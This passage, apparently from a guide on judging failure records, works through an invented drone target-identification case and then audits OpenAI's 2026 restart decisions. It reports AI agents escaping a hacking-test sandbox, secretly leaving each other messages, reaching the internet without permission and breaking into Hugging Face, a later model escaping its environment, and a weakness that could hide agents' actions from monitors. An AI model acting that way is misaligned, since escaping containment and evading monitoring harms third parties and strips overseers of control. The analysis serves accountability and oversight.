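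The remaining option is to judge the retrained version on its own record. It has no hours yet, so to meet the limit it needs 3.00 ÷ 0.0005, or about 6,000 hours without a serious misidentification. Under Littlewood and Wright's running total, it would need only 3,500 more hours, because the total required after three failures is 15,500. But their method does not allow for a repair that causes problems elsewhere, so 6,000 is the safer figure for a retrained model.

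The old version's record is still of some use in judging the new one. Testers can replay its three failures, and the risk owner can closely watch how the new version performs on tankers and at dusk. The record also makes it reasonable to run a trial, which it wouldn't if the old model had failed thirty times.

### How the coast could break the calculation

All of these figures are based on the assumptions that serious misidentifications are independent of each other, that they happen at the same steady rate per hour on the coast and in the highlands, and that someone notices every one.

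Traffic alone could make the last assumption false. Suppose the coast road carries 60 vehicles an hour, three times as many as the highland roads. If the error rate per vehicle stays the same, three misidentifications in 12,000 hours become nine, or 7.5 per 10,000 hours. The simple estimate for the coast would then exceed its limit, even though the system is no less accurate. Measuring errors per vehicle instead of per hour would have made this visible from the start.

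The light matters too, because only 2,400 of the highland hours were at dusk or in the dark, and the tractor failure happened in those hours. One failure in 2,400 hours gives an upper bound of about 20 failures per 10,000 hours, four times the limit. In winter the coastal drones would spend half their time in dusk or darkness.

The risk owner might consider approving the old model for daylight only. If the display correction gets full credit, one failure remains in 9,600 daylight hours and the bound is 4.9, which barely passes. However, this calculation splits the record at dusk because a failure happened at dusk, which makes the daylight half look better than it should. Approving the old model would also leave the tanker fault uncorrected.

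Other differences are harder to quantify. Coastal operators may have 20 seconds for a decision that took two minutes in the highlands, so they would catch fewer of the aid's errors. Ten drones over the same port in the same fog would not provide ten independent tests. An enemy on the coast might use decoys or disguise military vehicles as civilian ones, and the limit doesn't count military vehicles mistaken for civilian ones.

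### The decision

This record best supports a monitored trial of the retrained version on the coast. The trial has to take place there because more highland hours would provide little evidence about traffic, fog or coastal operators. Ten drones flying 25 hours a week each would take 24 weeks to reach 6,000 hours, long enough to include some winter weather.

The risk owner should decide before the trial what will happen after a failure. Even a version with a true failure rate of 2.5 per 10,000 hours, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 6,000 hours without a failure. After a single failure, the total test time required rises to about 9,500 hours. Allowing this second chance raises the probability that a version exactly at the limit will pass from 5% to 7.6%, so a strict risk owner would ask for somewhat more than 9,500 hours.

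The written decision might look like this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Monitored trial of the retrained version on the coast, for 6,000 hours |
| Figures | Old record: upper bound of 2.5 per 10,000 hours without the three failures and 6.5 with them; limit 5 |
| Credit given | Display failure dropped; old hours and tanker failure both set aside for the new model; tractor failure unexplained |
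| Restriction | No attack on a target the aid has identified unless a second source confirms it |
| Monitoring | A named officer compares every reported target with the second source and totals hours and vehicles each week |
| After a failure | The trial stops until the risk owner has reviewed the evidence |
| Reasons for not approving now | No record for the new model; three times the traffic; few hours at dusk |

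The highland command can keep using the aid in the meantime. It accepted a limit of 10 per 10,000 hours because few civilians drive there, and 6.5 is within that limit. The command should still receive the findings about tankers and dusk.

### How OpenAI decided to resume

OpenAI made several decisions of this kind in 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which are learned systems, were taking a test of hacking skill in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test. Nobody had told them to do this. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack.

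The least successful of these decisions came before the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Engineers took it offline, removed the login details the agents had misused and blocked the weakness the agents had found.

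The tests restarted on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another weakness, rebuilt their message board and returned to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

Under the procedure above, the restart would have failed at the first step. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, even though another team had seen signs of it six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The component, conditions and task were also about to recur, since the same kinds of agent were returning to the same test with access to a rebuilt copy of the same service.

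The correction, rebuilding the service, wiped the message board but did not address what the model behind most of the attack had learned while training with the board in place. OpenAI found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded agents for improvised communication, and thinks this probably made a new message board more likely.

#### The August restart

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned training run stayed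 on hold while the company sought "more evidence of alignment".

That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. This is a different condition from having more evidence of alignment, and neither post states how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI did publish one good test. It gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test, along with a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, never tried.

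This resembles the fresh variants on which a corrected camera should be tested, but it has weaknesses as evidence. The announcement's text doesn't give the number of tests, and 30 clean tests would be much weaker evidence than 3,000. Most of the July activity came from an internal research model, not from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison leaves out the model that produced most of it. The restarted training run was for later versions of Astra, so a clean result for Astra was evidence about their predecessor.

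*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) states that OpenAI dropped an October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 1 September, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within scope. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of OpenAI holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

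#### The September incident and the October restart

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get out of its offline environment. OpenAI paused its frontier training (the training of its most capable models), then had teams of its own AI agents look for more ways out, a practice called red-teaming. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

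The red-teaming was a stronger basis for a restart than anything OpenAI reported for July. It tested for unknown weaknesses as well as the one that had just caused trouble, and it found some, including ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired them before training resumed. The company concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, so difficult or visible routes may remain. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), describes the red-teaming as part of the safety cases the company uses to decide whether training can proceed. It doesn't give the length of the agents' search, which an outsider would need to judge the result.

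The September escape doesn't prove that the August restart was wrong. OpenAI contained the incident and had planned for single safeguards to fail sometimes. But it had published no limit on how often a model might escape, so nobody outside the company could tell whether one escape in 23 days was better or worse than OpenAI expected.

#### Which conditions could anyone check?

The table sets out the conditions OpenAI stated for resuming or continuing its work.

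| Decision | Stated condition | Checkable as worded? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the hacking tests, 7 July | None announced beforehand | No |
| Restart the largest training run, 28 August | "More evidence of alignment"; later, new requirements in place | No, without a threshold or a list of completed requirements |
| Let training and tests with tools continue | Monitoring throughout; responders pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts | Yes, from the alert logs |
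| Restart frontier training, 1 October | Stronger containment, no live internet access, and red-teaming | Partly; outsiders could test the isolation, but the red-teaming has no stated pass mark |
| Release GPT-6.1 Astra | Meet OpenAI's safety standards | No |
| Give models in training live internet access again | Safeguards good enough to "justify broader internet access" | No |

The last condition comes from Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, which points out that OpenAI didn't describe the improvements it has in mind.

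The 30-minute rule is the best of these because it specifies an action and a time. An auditor could use the logs to check how many serious alerts came in, how quickly responders reacted, and how often work continued when it should have stopped. OpenAI could have made the August condition similarly specific, for example by requiring that the newest saved version of the model make no attempts to break out in 3,000 new tests chosen by an outside reviewer.

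There are fair objections to publishing such numbers. Developers might train for a fixed test, and details of containment could help attackers. The risks are also changing so fast that a threshold set in August might be out of date by October. OpenAI could answer most of these objections by giving the tests and thresholds to outside reviewers in confidence and publishing only whether the model passed.

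On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which includes the restart and the attack but not the warning signs of May and June or the corrections made afterwards.

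In October the same two organisations reported that a separate pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this, so a FRACAS board would leave those items open.

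OpenAI's check on its monitoring calls for similar caution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, testing it on the July attack is like testing an image classifier on a picture of an ambulance from its training data. Its record on new kinds of behaviour would be better evidence.

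OpenAI also makes the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) while it was deciding whether to restart its largest run. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. By 28 September, it held that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration.

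OpenAI disclosed a good deal, though this put it at some disadvantage. It published the mistaken advice its staff gave on 27 June, held back a model it could have sold, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without those disclosures, nobody outside the company could compare its restarts.

### Signs of a poor decision

An official who inherits an authorisation, or an auditor who reviews one, can often tell from the file whether anyone weighed the record properly.

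The easiest sign to spot is a count of failures with no exposure figure. "Three misidentifications" could have occurred over 12,000 hours of use or over 300. "No misidentifications" has the same problem, since the border police in the invented case could truthfully have reported it after one afternoon of use.

Closed items without test results are another warning. If the file contains only the date of a software update, whoever closed the item may have checked only that a correction exists. OpenAI's engineers had blocked a real weakness by 7 July, and an item for that weakness alone could accurately have been marked "closed" while the agents were finding the next one.

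The word "resolved" is suspect when it is the only description of a failure, because it can mean that engineers found and removed the cause, that the error hasn't come back, or that the supplier stopped looking. In the invented case, it would have covered a retrained model, a corrected display and an unexplained failure involving a tractor, each of which called for different treatment. The person who wrote "resolved" can usually explain it in two sentences. If nobody can, the failure should count as unexplained.

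Finally, a file may contain sensible limits that nobody monitors. "Daylight only" requires a clock in the software or a person who reads the logs, and "no more than 5 per 10,000 hours" requires someone to count both the events and the hours. Monitoring takes substantial resources, which is one reason people leave it out. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the risk owner can't say who would notice a breach and how soon, they have in effect approved the system without the limit.
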